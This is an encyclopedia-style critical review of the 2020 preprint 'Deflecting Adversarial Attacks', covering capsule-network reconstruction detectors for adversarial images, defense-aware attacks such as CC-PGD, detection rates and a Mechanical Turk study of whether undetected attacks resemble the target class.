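# "Deflecting Adversarial Attacks": the 2020 preprint by Yao Qin, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues

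## Adversarial examples, detection and capsule networks before 2020

*Deflecting Adversarial Attacks* is a preprint that Yao Qin, Nicholas Frosst, Colin Raffel, Garrison Cottrell and Geoffrey Hinton, of the University of California, San Diego and Google Brain, posted in February 2020. It describes an image classifier built from capsules, an unusual kind of network component, with added checks that flag images altered to fool it. The main claim is that many of the altered images that get past the checks look to people like the class the attacker was aiming for, so people and the network give the same answer. Qin and colleagues call such attacks "deflected" and present this as a step towards ending a long run of defenses that other researchers soon broke.

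### What an attack is

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reported that changes too small to see could make a network give almost any answer for an image, and called the altered images "adversarial examples". An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a classifier gets it wrong but a person would not. Other networks often misclassified the same altered images, even when they had different layers or training data.

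Most work limits the attacker with a perturbation bound, written ε, which is the most that any pixel value may change. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 255, so a bound of 8/255 lets the attacker move each one by at most eight steps. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defenses, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) state the assumption behind the bound, which is that a small enough change leaves the true class of the image the same, so the classifier's answer should not change either. The idea of deflection depends on cases where that assumption fails.

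An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it outputs the wrong class the attacker chose, called the target class. A white-box attacker has full access to the model's parameters, and a black-box attacker does not. In the work that led up to the preprint, a black-box attacker typically trains a substitute model of the same architecture, attacks the substitute, and tries the resulting images on the real model. Carlini and colleagues insist that a fair test, white-box or black-box, assumes the attacker knows how the defense works.

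The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). Its forerunner, the fast gradient sign method of *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), takes a single step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the many-step version the yardstick. A targeted attack runs as follows:

1. Start from a random point within ε of the original image.
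2. Compute the gradient of the loss for the target class with respect to every pixel. This gives the direction in which each pixel has to move for the network to favor the target class more.
3. Move every pixel a small fixed amount α in that direction, using only the sign of the gradient and ignoring its size.
4. Pull back any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value.
5. Return to step 2, and stop after a set number of rounds.

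With x′ for the current image, t for the target class and L for the loss, one round is

x′ ← clip( x′ − α · sign(∇L(x′, t)) )

where "clip" stands for step 4. For their hardest test on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small color images of ten kinds of object, Mądry and colleagues took 20 steps of 2/255 each under a bound of 8/255. As late as December 2025, *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still described PGD as the standard benchmark for defenses.

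Mądry and colleagues also used PGD to build a defense. They trained a network on attacked images with the correct labels, a method called adversarial training. Their CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly and 45.8% of images under the 20-step attack. That is a large drop, but later attacks could not reduce the accuracy on attacked images to zero, as they did for most defenses of the time.

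### Defenses and breaks up to 2019

Since correct classification under attack proved so hard, some researchers turned to detection, in which a second mechanism flags adversarial images so that the system can reject them even if the classifier is fooled. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, defeated ten such detectors from seven papers, mostly by writing a better loss function for the attacker. One detector was a second network trained to tell altered MNIST images (small grayscale scans of handwritten digits) from clean ones. It caught 98% of attacks when the attacker didn't know about it. Carlini and Wagner then combined the classifier and detector into a single function with "adversarial" as an eleventh class, ran a targeted attack on it, and fooled both every time. An attack designed against a particular defense is called a defense-aware attack.

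Other defenses looked strong only because they disrupted the gradients that PGD uses to find adversarial examples. In this effect, called gradient masking, a defense makes the gradient vanish, randomizes it, or adds a step that has no derivative. PGD then fails, although adversarial examples still exist within the same bound. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on gradient masking. They broke six of these completely and one partially.

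They also listed symptoms that should raise suspicion, such as a one-step attack beating a many-step one, an attack with no perturbation bound failing on some images, or black-box attacks doing better than white-box ones. The last result is suspicious because a white-box attacker knows strictly more. It can happen because a substitute model has its own gradients, which may be usable. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) had already reported that images made on a substitute fooled one gradient-masked model at rates of up to 71.25%.

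In *The Odds are Odd*, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) detected adversarial images by adding random noise to an image and measuring how the classifier's scores for each class changed. An ordinary image's scores drift in no particular direction, while an adversarial image's scores tend to drift back towards the original class. A test for this drift caught 99% of PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 with a false positive rate (the share of unaltered images wrongly flagged) below 1%. Against their own defense-aware attack, which averaged its gradients over 100 noisy copies of the image, detection fell to 71.4% at a false positive rate of 4.5%.

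Five months later Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, used a more direct attack. They recorded the average scores that genuine images of the target class produce, with and without noise, and ran PGD until the altered image produced the same scores. The drift test caught at most 0.3% of these attacks at a false positive rate of 1%, and at most 2.2% at a rate of 5%. They then trained a new detector on their own attack, which raised detection to 62.7%, and wrote another defense-aware attack, which cut it to 1.7%. In their view, the detector failed because it relied on a property of images that a network does not need in order to classify well, and that an attacker can therefore imitate freely.

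Neural networks remain vulnerable to adversarial examples despite all of this work. A paper from February 2026 is titled *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*.

### Capsules and their reconstructions

Hinton's group had in mind a detector that would depend much more closely on the classification itself. They based it on an architecture that Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017) had proposed for other purposes in *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*.

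A unit in an ordinary network outputs one number. A capsule is a group of units whose output is a vector. The length of the vector signals that something is present, and its direction signals what form it takes, for instance how slanted a digit is or how thick its strokes are. So that length can stand for a probability, a capsule rescales its total input s to

v = ( ‖s‖² / (1 + ‖s‖²) ) · s / ‖s‖

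which keeps the direction, shrinks short vectors almost to zero and holds long ones just under 1. Each capsule also multiplies its output by learned matrices to predict the outputs of the capsules in the layer above. Over a few rounds, more of its output goes to those capsules whose actual output agrees with the prediction. The last layer has one capsule per class. The one with the longest output vector is the winning capsule, and its class is the network's prediction.

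As a training aid, Sabour and colleagues added a decoder, a small network that redraws the input image, which later became important for detection. The decoder receives the output of one class capsule (sixteen numbers in their digit network), with all other capsules set to zero. Its drawing is a class-conditional reconstruction. Training penalizes the squared difference between this drawing and the original image, which forces the capsule to hold enough detail to redraw the input. Slightly changing one of the sixteen numbers could make the redrawn digit wider or its tail longer. With the decoder, the error rate on MNIST fell from 0.35% to 0.25%.

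### From reconstruction to detection

In November 2018 Frosst, Sabour and Hinton (2018), in *DARCCC*, turned the decoder into a detector. (The name abbreviates "Detecting Adversaries by Reconstruction from Class Conditional Capsules".) Suppose an attacker makes a 6 come out as a 1. The capsule for 1 wins, the decoder draws something that leans towards a 1, and the drawing matches the input badly. So the detector measures the distance between the input x and its reconstruction r(x) from the winning capsule, and flags the image if

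‖r(x) − x‖₂ > θ

The threshold θ is the 95th percentile of the distances on clean validation images, so the false positive rate is about 5%. Setting the threshold requires no adversarial images, so the detector is not tuned to a particular attack.

They then attacked the detector themselves with R-BIM, which is similar to PGD but lowers the reconstruction distance as well as the classification loss. R-BIM defeated the detector, but it changed the network's answer less often than the ordinary attack did. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number digits from street photographs, several of the images it produced with 0 as the target class looked like zeros.

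This is the first sign of deflection in this line of work, but it is weak evidence. The bound in DARCCC's white-box tests grew with the number of steps, and the attack took 100 steps of 0.01 on pixel values between 0 and 1. In principle, the attacker could change any pixel from black to white, and so could simply draw a zero. The loose bound probably doesn't fully explain the result, though, because attacks on the convolutional networks in the comparison had the same freedom. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grayscale pictures of clothing, Frosst and colleagues found that only the attacks on the capsule model came to resemble the target class.

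The second forerunner, *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* (Qin, Frosst and colleagues, 2019), appeared at ICLR 2020 and was written by the same five people as the preprint, with Sara Sabour. It kept the single threshold and used fixed bounds of 0.3 on MNIST and 0.1, or roughly 25/255, in the main SVHN tests. Earlier papers had counted how many adversarial images a detector caught, but an attack that fails to fool the classifier does not need to be detected, so Qin, Frosst and colleagues reported two rates instead. For targeted attacks, the success rate is the share of attacks that make the classifier output the target class, whether or not they are detected. The undetected rate is the share of all attempted attacks that both fool the classifier and pass the detector.

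They compared the capsule network with two convolutional networks of the same size and similar accuracy. In one, they split the penultimate layer into a group of units for each class and gave the decoder only the group for the predicted class. In the other, the decoder received the whole layer.

They ran a defense-aware attack, the Reconstructive Attack, against all three. Each round first changes the pixels to make the classifier more likely to predict the target class, as PGD does. It then changes them again to bring the reconstruction from the newly predicted class closer to the altered image. A weight β balances the two stages, and they tuned it for each model and dataset to find the worst case for the defender. Combining both aims in one loss gave a weaker attack.

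The table gives their 2019 results for targeted white-box attacks, as success rate / undetected rate in percent.

| Model | MNIST, PGD | MNIST, Reconstructive Attack | SVHN, PGD | SVHN, Reconstructive Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capsule network | 86 / 0 | 50.7 / 33.7 | 84 / 46 | 82.0 / 79.2 |
| Convolutional, predicted class only | 95 / 0 | 98.6 / 68.1 | 99 / 90 | 99.0 / 97.9 |
| Convolutional, whole layer | 100 / 0 | 95.5 / 71.2 | 100 / 86 | 99.5 / 99.3 |

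On MNIST, ordinary PGD never got past the capsule network's detector, and the Reconstructive Attack got a third of its attempts through only by giving up much of its success at fooling the classifier. On SVHN, evading the detector barely reduced the success rate, from 84% to 82.0%, and the detector caught only about 3% of the attacks that fooled the classifier. Even an attacker who ignored the detector got 46% of attempts past it with PGD, and 90% with another standard method, the Carlini-Wagner attack. Qin and colleagues attributed this to the distance measure, since pixel-by-pixel distance tracks visual similarity less well in color images than in MNIST's plain digits. The capsule network did better than its rivals in every comparison (though whether capsules resist attack in general was already in dispute), but its detector was a weak defense on SVHN, where it let through four in five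 attempts by the Reconstructive Attack. The 2020 preprint adds two more detectors and introduces a new attack against all three at once.

Qin and colleagues also offered another interpretation of the SVHN results, after looking at which classes an attacker could turn into which. On Fashion-MNIST, success against the capsule network varied widely between pairs of classes and was higher when the two looked alike. The convolutional networks showed no such pattern. For SVHN, the researchers printed a random sample of images that had fooled each model and escaped detection, with 0 as the target class and ε = 25/255. Many of those made against the capsule network resembled zeros, which rarely happened with the convolutional networks. A detector that passes such an image is, they wrote, "arguably behaving correctly", and in that case the 79.2% figure overstates the failure. The size of the overstatement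 can't be determined from the paper, because they judged only a small sample by eye.

They were less hopeful about larger images. DARCCC had suggested that pixel distance might stop reflecting what a picture shows on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large collection of varied photographs. By 2019 the group had a capsule network with a deeper decoder running on CIFAR-10, at 92.2% accuracy on clean images, but the doubt about ImageNet remained. Qin and colleagues also noted that an ImageNet photograph usually contains much besides the labelled object, and wrote that redrawing the entire scene from the capsule of one class "seems misguided".

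## How the network detects attacks

In the 2020 preprint, Qin and colleagues give the network extra capsules for the background, so that one class capsule no longer has to reconstruct the whole image. They also add two detectors that need no distance threshold, and train the network to produce reconstructions that its own classifier can recognize.

### The network

The classifier begins as an ordinary convolutional network. An image of 32 by 32 pixels passes through six convolutional layers, which respond to small local patterns. Averaging steps after the second and fourth layers each halve the width and height of the layer's output. In the SVHN version, the final convolutional layer outputs 8,192 numbers, which the network groups into 16 capsules of 512 numbers each.

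These capsules feed a final layer of 25, made up of the ten class capsules and fifteen background capsules. Qin and colleagues intended the background capsules for whatever else the picture contains, such as the neighboring digits of a house number. Each of the 25 outputs only four numbers on SVHN and eight on CIFAR-10.

The preprint's capsule networks may omit the original design's routing by agreement, because they use only one round of routing. In the procedure of Sabour and colleagues, the first round splits each capsule's output equally, and agreement affects the split only from the second round on. If the preprint's networks follow this procedure, all they keep of the original design is the vector outputs and the reconstruction from one class at a time. This may reduce accuracy only slightly. On MNIST, Sabour and colleagues measured an error rate of 0.29% with one round and 0.25% with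 three.

The second part is the reconstruction network, which serves the same purpose as the decoder in the earlier papers. It receives the winning capsule and all fifteen background capsules, with zeros in place of the nine losing class capsules. Two fully connected layers expand this input, and three convolutional layers turn it into a color picture of the original size. On SVHN the input has 64 numbers, not counting the zeros, and only four are from the winning capsule. The design doesn't prevent the background capsules from also encoding the object, so finding out how much a reconstruction depends on the winning class requires testing the trained network.

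### The cycle-consistency loss

Training minimizes a sum of three losses. One is the margin loss of Sabour and colleagues, which for each class k is

L_k = T_k · max(0, 0.9 − ‖v_k‖)² + 0.5 · (1 − T_k) · max(0, ‖v_k‖ − 0.1)²

Here v_k is the output vector of the capsule for class k, and T_k is 1 if the image belongs to that class and 0 if it doesn't. The loss is zero when the correct capsule's vector is longer than 0.9 and all the others are shorter than 0.1. Another loss is the reconstruction loss.

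The new one is the cycle-consistency loss. The network feeds the reconstruction from the winning capsule back into its own classifier and compares the two predictions:

ℓ_cyc = H( f(r(v_win)), f(x) )

In this formula, x is the input, f(x) is the classifier's predicted class for x, and r(v_win) is the reconstruction from the winning capsule (the formula omits the background capsules for brevity). H is the cross-entropy, which is large when the classifier gives the reconstruction a low probability of belonging to class f(x). Qin and colleagues multiply this loss by 0.0005 before adding it to the other losses. The loss measures only whether the network classifies the reconstruction the same way as the input, since f(x) is the network's own prediction and may be wrong.

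The new loss is meant to make the winning capsule's reconstructions look more like real members of the class. Pixel distance alone doesn't guarantee this, because a blurry picture can be close to a photograph of a cat in every pixel and still not be recognizable as a cat. When Qin and colleagues trained the same network without the new loss, the network assigned the reconstruction to a different class from the input on 33.46% of clean CIFAR-10 test images. A detector based on such disagreements would reject a third of clean images. With the loss, the three detectors together can run at a false positive rate of 5%, so disagreements on clean images must be rarer than that.

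Qin and colleagues also compared the two networks under their defense-aware attack. The one trained with the loss had the lower undetected rate, but it had one more detector, because they had to leave the unusable one out of the other network. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the difference came from better reconstructions and how much from the extra detector.

### Three detectors

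All three detectors use reconstructions and can be set up without adversarial examples. The Global Threshold Detector, which dates from 2019, flags an image if its reconstruction error, ‖r(v_win) − x‖₂, exceeds the threshold θ.

The Local Best Detector runs the reconstruction network ten times, once for each class capsule, with the same background capsules each time. It flags the image if some losing capsule produces a closer match than the winner:

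argmin_j ‖r(v_j) − x‖₂ ≠ f(x)

Training reduces only the winning capsule's reconstruction error, and Qin and colleagues think this is why the winner's reconstruction normally matches a clean image best. Cluttered photographs are harder to reconstruct than plain ones, and a single threshold for all images can't account for this. The detector should be less affected because it compares ten distances for the same image.

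The Cycle-Consistency Detector flags an image if the classifier assigns the reconstruction to a different class from the input:

f(r(v_win)) ≠ f(x)

An ordinary attack changes the prediction but barely changes how the image looks. The reconstruction then tends to be blurry or to resemble the original image, and the classifier often doesn't assign the reconstruction to the target class.

The system flags an image if any of its three detectors fires. An attacker therefore has to get past all three, but each detector also adds false positives. Only the Global Threshold Detector has an adjustable setting, θ. Raising θ can remove that detector's false positives but not those of the other two, so the system's false positive rate can't fall below the rate those two produce together.

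The preprint illustrates the detectors with an image of a 4 that a PGD attack turns into a 3 for the classifier. Qin (2020), in *Detecting, Diagnosing, Deflecting and Designing Adversarial Attacks*, a dissertation that includes the preprint as a chapter, gives the reconstruction errors for all ten class capsules:

| Class capsule | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
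| Clean image | 41 | 39 | 7 | 17 | 4 | 61 | 48 | 20 | 13 | 16 |
| Attacked image | 14 | 10 | 14 | 10 | 9 | 16 | 10 | 10 | 12 | 10 |

On the clean image, capsule 4 wins with an error of 4, the smallest of any capsule. The classifier also classifies its reconstruction as the digit 4, so neither of the new detectors fires. On the attacked image, capsule 3 wins with an error of 10, but capsule 4 has a smaller error of 9, so the Local Best Detector fires. The classifier classifies capsule 3's reconstruction as the digit 4, so the Cycle-Consistency Detector fires too. The Global Threshold Detector also fires if the winner's error, which has risen from 4 to 10, now exceeds θ.

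In the clean row, changing only the class capsule gives errors from 4 to 61, so that capsule matters despite its small share of the input. On the attacked image the errors range from 9 to 16, and five capsules tie at 10. The Local Best Detector caught this attack by a single point, and might have missed a slightly different perturbation.

### An attack on all three

To test the system, Qin and colleagues wrote a defense-aware attack, CC-PGD. It has to make the classifier output the target class and also satisfy each detector. Like the Reconstructive Attack of 2019, it follows each PGD step towards the target class with a second step. Here the second step lowers a loss built from one term for each detector:

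ℓ_r(x′) = α₁ · ‖r(v_win) − x′‖₂ − α₂ · D(x′) + α₃ · H( f(r(v_win)), f(x′) )

where x′ is the altered image and D(x′) is the average distance between x′ and the reconstructions from the nine losing capsules. The α₁ term brings the winner's reconstruction closer to the image, to stay under the global threshold. The α₂ term has a minus sign, so lowering the loss pushes the losing reconstructions away and leaves the winner's as the best match. With the α₃ term, the attack makes the classifier give the reconstruction the same class as the image. The three weights control how much effort goes into each detector, and Qin and colleagues settled on 1, 0 and 20, which leaves out the term for the Local Best Detector.

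The second step otherwise works like a PGD step. Its loss is computed for whichever capsule is winning at that moment. Early in an attack, this may still be the original class's capsule, in which case the second step improves that class's reconstruction and can work against the first step. Once the target class's capsule is winning, both steps favor the target class.

### Success rates and undetected rates

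The networks correctly classify 96.5% of clean SVHN images and 92.6% of clean CIFAR-10 images. Qin and colleagues attacked them with 200 rounds of PGD and CC-PGD, under bounds of 16/255 on SVHN and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. They also used two standard attacks that measure the size of a perturbation differently. EAD keeps the sum of all pixel changes small, and the Carlini-Wagner attack (CW) keeps their Euclidean length small. All four attacks are targeted. The table gives their success rates in percent, before any detector is applied.

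| Attack | SVHN, white-box | SVHN, black-box | CIFAR-10, white-box | CIFAR-10, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAD | 100.0 | 10.1 | 100.0 | 6.9 |
| CW | 97.6 | 1.7 | 78.0 | 1.6 |
| PGD | 96.0 | 28.7 | 49.3 | 15.5 |
| CC-PGD | 69.0 | 37.0 | 46.8 | 12.9 |

On SVHN, the white-box success rate falls from 96.0% with PGD to 69.0% with CC-PGD, which tries to evade the detectors. Qin and colleagues read this as a sign that an attacker has to accept a lower success rate to stay undetected. On CIFAR-10, the drop is only 2.5 percentage points.

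Of the three standard attacks, PGD did best against the detectors. Its white-box undetected rate was below 10% on SVHN at a small false positive rate, and about 22% on CIFAR-10 at the lowest false positive rate the system could reach. The SVHN figure is not directly comparable with the 2019 result, in which 46% of PGD attacks got through, because the earlier tests allowed perturbations of about 25/255 and used a different network. A test on SVHN that changed only the detectors gives better evidence for the new ones. The global threshold alone did not catch the attacks effectively, and the combination of all three detectors always did best.

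The best single detector depends on the attack. At low false positive rates, the Cycle-Consistency Detector caught more EAD, CW and PGD attacks than the other detectors, but Qin reports in the dissertation that it performed worse than the Local Best Detector under CC-PGD. This fits the weights of CC-PGD, which concentrate on the Cycle-Consistency Detector.

For CIFAR-10, the preprint compares the whole capsule system with two earlier detectors at a false positive rate of 5% and a perturbation bound of 8/255. One is the drift test of Roth and colleagues. The other is a small neural network that Hosseini and colleagues trained on the same kind of evidence: the classifier's scores for an image with and without added noise. Under defense-aware attack, the undetected rate was 97.8% for the drift test, 98.4% for the small network and 28.9% for the capsule system.

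Against CW the order was reversed, with undetected rates of 0.1%, 0.0% and 4.6%. But this row probably compares different attacks that share a name. The figures for the older detectors come from Hosseini and colleagues, whose "CW" is PGD with a loss function from Carlini and Wagner. Qin and colleagues describe theirs as the original attack, which limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation.

### The classifier's share and the detectors' share

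An undetected rate of 28.9% might suggest that the detectors catch about 70% of attacks. They catch far fewer, because the undetected rate, as Qin and colleagues defined it in 2019, is a share of all attempts, including those that never fooled the classifier. Dividing it by the success rate, which the preprint doesn't do, gives the share of successful attacks that the detectors miss. For 1,000 white-box attempts on CIFAR-10 the numbers are:

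| Attack | Fool the classifier | Also pass the detectors | Share of successful attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CW | 780 | 46 | 6% |
| PGD | 493 | about 220 | about 45% |
| CC-PGD | 468 | 289 | 62% |

The PGD row shows results at the lowest false positive rate, and the other two rows at a rate of 5%. At 5%, the detectors would miss no more PGD attacks than they do at the lowest rate.

The detectors catch nearly all successful CW attacks, but only about 38% of successful CC-PGD attacks, which are designed to evade them. Of the 711 CC-PGD attempts that fail, 532 fail because the classifier doesn't output the target class, and the detectors stop only the other 179. The classifier may still have misclassified some of the 532 as a third class, which would count as a success in an untargeted attack.

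In the black-box tests, the detectors seem to contribute even less. The highest undetected rate on CIFAR-10 was around 13%, which Qin and colleagues present as successful detection. Only PGD and CC-PGD fooled the classifier often enough to reach that figure, with success rates of 15.5% and 12.9%, so the detectors missed at least four in five of one method's successful attacks at that setting. The undetected rate was low mainly because few attacks made on the substitute model also fooled the real one.

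The same distinction changes the comparison with the earlier detectors. Hosseini and colleagues attacked a standard network, ResNet-56, whose accuracy on clean images was 92.7%, almost the same as the capsule network's. They tuned their attacks to fool it more than 99% of the time and reported how many attacks each detector caught. Qin and colleagues converted these figures into undetected rates by assuming a success rate close to 100%, as they explain in a footnote. For the older detectors, the share of successful attacks missed is therefore about the same as the undetected rate, roughly 98%. The capsule system missed 62% of successful attacks. This is still clearly better, but the gap is 36 percentage points, compared with 69 in the preprint. The rest of the preprint's gap arises because the capsule network was harder to fool.

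The 62% might not hold if someone attached the detectors to another classifier. An attacker who uses most of the perturbation bound to reach the target class has little left for evading detection, so a classifier that is hard to fool probably helps its detectors too. How much it helps depends on why half of the PGD attacks failed on CIFAR-10, since a weak attack would produce the same numbers as a robust network.

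All of these rates also depend on the assumption that an attacked image still looks like its original class, which Qin and colleagues question. Some of the 289 undetected attacks may have been deflected.

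## What deflection means and what the human study found

An attack that fools the classifier and passes the detectors normally counts as a failure of the defense. Qin and colleagues make an exception when the altered image has come to look like the target class, and they call this deflecting the attack. Their example is an attack that alters a picture of a 0 to make the network classify it as an 8. A network that defends against the attack still classifies the picture as a 0, and one that detects the attack flags the picture. A network that deflects the attack classifies the picture as an 8, but the altered picture also looks like an 8 to people.

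### Defended, fooled or deflected

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, use a notation that makes the distinction exact. They write O(x) for the class that people assign to an image x, with the value ⊥ if people can't assign it to any class. Suppose an attacker alters an image of class y, aiming for the target class t. Leaving aside third classes and unreadable images, there are four possible outcomes:

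| | Classifier answers y | Classifier answers t |
|---|---|---|
| People see y | Defended | Adversarial example |
| People see t | Invariance error | Deflected |

In an invariance error, the 0 has turned into an 8, but the network still classifies it as a 0. Detectors may flag an image in any of the four cells. Standard tests assume that the bottom row is empty, because no change within the perturbation bound is supposed to alter what people see, so they count a deflected attack as a success for the attacker and an invariance error as a success for the defense.

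Deflection is possible only if the bound is large enough. Tramèr and colleagues define the smallest change that makes people see a different class as

ε*(x) = min { ‖Δ‖ : O(x + Δ) ∉ {y, ⊥} }

where Δ is the change to the image. If ε is smaller than ε*(x), every altered version within the bound still looks like class y or like nothing in particular. The network can't deflect any attack on such an image, and has to resist it or detect it.

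The claim became more cautious between the 2019 draft and the 2020 preprint. In the draft, the network was "forcing" the attacker to produce images that resemble the target class. Synced's *Google Brain’s Nicholas Frosst on Adversarial Examples and Emotional Responses*, a report on a talk Frosst gave in Montréal, used the same word. In the preprint, the network "often pressures" the attacker to do so. A single undetected attack that still looked like its original class would refute the 2019 claim, but testing the 2020 claim takes a human study because it concerns how often undetected attacks resemble the target class.

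### The argument

The case for deflection has three steps:

1. An image is adversarial only if people and the classifier disagree about it.
2. People assign the successful attacks that pass the detectors to the target class.
3. The classifier's answers on these images are therefore not errors, and the cycle of attack and defense can end.

The detectors give some reason to expect step 2. To pass them, an image has to be close to what the network draws from the target class's capsule, and the classifier has to recognize that drawing as the target class. If the capsule for 8 can only draw 8s, an image that matches its drawing should look like an 8. Qin also argues that the capsule network's gradients point towards real images of the target class, so an attacker who follows them ends up making the image look like that class. Neither explanation guarantees this result, because the background capsules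 also contribute to the drawing and may help to reproduce the original digit.

Step 1 departs from the group's earlier definition. The 2020 argument treats what people see as the correct answer. In their 2019 paper on detection, Qin and colleagues called an image adversarial if the classifier's answer differed from the label of the original image. They added that target-like images stop being adversarial because they "may also be misclassified by humans", which implies that the people are wrong too.

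### The human study

Qin and colleagues tested step 2 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants saw one SVHN image at a time and were asked to name the digit in it, from 0 to 9. If an image contained several digits, they were asked to name the one closest to the center. They had no time limit and did not know the purpose of the study. Five people labeled each of 1,500 images, which were drawn at random from five sets. Every attack had a perturbation bound of 16/255.

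| Images | Network attacked | Attack methods | Detectors applied | Read as the target class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | none | none | no | not applicable |
| Successful black-box attacks | capsule | PGD, CC-PGD | yes, undetected only | 69.7% |
| Successful white-box attacks | capsule | PGD, CC-PGD | yes, undetected only | lower, shown only in a chart |
| Successful black-box attacks | convolutional | PGD | no | 14.3% |
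| Successful white-box attacks | convolutional | PGD | no | shown only in a chart |

The convolutional network has the same architecture as the capsule network's classifier, except that an ordinary convolutional layer replaces the capsule layer. Its figure of 14.3% shows that attacks within a bound of 16/255 can sometimes change what people see, even when they target a plain network. The capsule network's figure is almost five times as high.

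The denominator of the 69.7% figure is less clear. In describing their method, Qin and colleagues say they calculate the percentage of "uniformly labeled images", meaning those to which all five people gave the same label. Images on which people disagreed would then be excluded. If the five agreed on only 80% of the undetected attacks, for example, they would have unanimously labeled about 56% of all undetected attacks as the target class. However, in a summary supplied to Synced in April 2020, Qin and colleagues said that people classified 70% of the undetected black-box attacks "unanimously" as the target class. Here the denominator is all the undetected attacks, and an image on which people disagreed counts as not deflected.

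The percentages are slight evidence for the version in the summary. If the five sets were equal in size, each had 300 images, and 69.7% and 14.3% would be 209 and 43 of them. Only about three in ten percentages with one decimal place correspond to a whole number out of 300, so it would be a mild coincidence for both to do so if the denominators were different.

If the summary is right, an image counted as deflected only when all five people read it as the target, so a majority vote would probably have given a higher figure. Participants also could not answer that an image showed no digit, but five people guessing at an unreadable image would rarely agree. Choices like these can greatly affect the results. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reanalyzed an earlier labeling study and added new experiments. It found that people and networks agreed only weakly and that the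 agreement depended heavily on the experimental design.

The lower white-box figure is a problem for the argument because white-box attacks fool the classifier far more often than black-box ones. Qin and colleagues emphasize the black-box result because they consider that setting more practical, but a defense that is supposed to end the cycle has to work in both.

### Did the network cause the resemblance?

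"Often pressures" is a causal claim, and the comparison with the convolutional network can't establish it. The two black-box sets differ in the network under attack, the attack methods and, most importantly, the use of detectors. The capsule set contains only attacks that were made on a substitute network, fooled the real one and passed three detectors. An image that happens to look like an 8 is more likely to fool the network and pass the detectors. The detectors could therefore raise the share of target-like images just by removing the others, without any pressure on the attacker.

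For example, the PGD attacks in the set were made without taking the detectors into account, so the need to evade detection can't explain why one looks like an 8. If the undetected PGD images look like the target class, either the capsule network's gradients produced the resemblance or the detectors removed the images that lacked it. Asking people to label the *detected* attacks as well would help to separate these explanations, but none of the five sets contains any. If the detected attacks also looked like the target class about 70% of the time, the gradients would be the explanation.

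Filtering might be good enough for someone using the system, since a detector is useful if people would classify most of the images it lets through the same way as the model does. But the result then applies to far fewer attacks than 69.7% may suggest. No more than 37% of black-box attempts on SVHN succeeded before detection. Even if the detectors had caught none of these, at most about a quarter of all black-box attempts would have ended in deflection.

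The other 30% of undetected attacks matter more for the claim that the cycle can end. People may have disagreed about some of these images, but any that still look like their original class are ordinary adversarial examples. An attacker who needs only one can generate many undetected images and pick one that hasn't visibly changed. None of the attacks in the study is designed to do this. Even CC-PGD's loss has no term that keeps the image recognizable as the original digit. An attacker could add one, or use a smaller perturbation bound and accept a lower success rate.

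### CIFAR-10

Qin and colleagues did not run a human study on CIFAR-10. They show one chosen example for each of the ten target classes, such as a deer altered to resemble a bird and a ship altered to resemble an automobile. They concede that attacks on this dataset "do not reliably resemble the target class", although the altered images are much harder to identify than the originals.

The examples also use a bound of 25/255, about three times the 8/255 used in the detection tests. According to Tramèr and colleagues, Sharif and colleagues showed in 2018 that changes of 25/255 can reliably fool human labelers on CIFAR-10. Ten selected pictures at that bound are therefore weak evidence of what the capsule network contributes. They also can't show whether the undetected attacks at 8/255 were deflected, and nearly all of those may be real errors.

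### Target-like attacks on other networks

Other kinds of network can produce the same effect. Tramèr and colleagues cite work by Tsipras and colleagues, who gradually turned images of one CIFAR-10 class into another, within a bound of 32/255, using a network that resists only very small perturbations. They also cite Co and colleagues, who used changes of 16/255, the bound in the SVHN study, to make a photograph of a cat look like a shower curtain print. Random changes of that size have no such effect, so the direction of the change matters as well as its size.

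The best evidence at a tighter bound comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They used adversarial training on a large convolutional network. It classified 73.71% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, with a bound of 8/255, and got the other 2,629 wrong. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labeled the attacked versions of those images, and the three people then labeled the originals.

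On average, the people classified about 64% of the attacked images correctly, a much lower share than for the originals. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if two of the four labelers gave the original class, or if one did so with high confidence. Of the 2,629 images, 727 were invalid. For about 280 of the invalid images (39%), most of the labelers gave the same wrong class as the network. These attacks were in effect deflected, although they only had to produce any wrong class rather than a chosen one. They made up about 11% of the attacks that fooled the network, which had no capsules, reconstructions or detectors.

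The 11% is not directly comparable with the 69.7% on SVHN, where the bound was twice as large and detectors had filtered the images. There were also only four labelers, three of them researchers on the project. But the study shows that adversarial training alone can lead to attacks that resemble the target class. Bartoldson and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Gaziv and colleagues, which found that attack images fool people more easily if the network used to make them was first trained to resist attacks. This suggests that the cause may be robustness in general rather than anything particular to capsules. Qin and colleagues did not include an adversarially trained convolutional network, which would have been the natural control for the SVHN study. Their plain network was easy to fool, so attacks on it could succeed without changing much of what the picture showed.

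### Errors the study could not find

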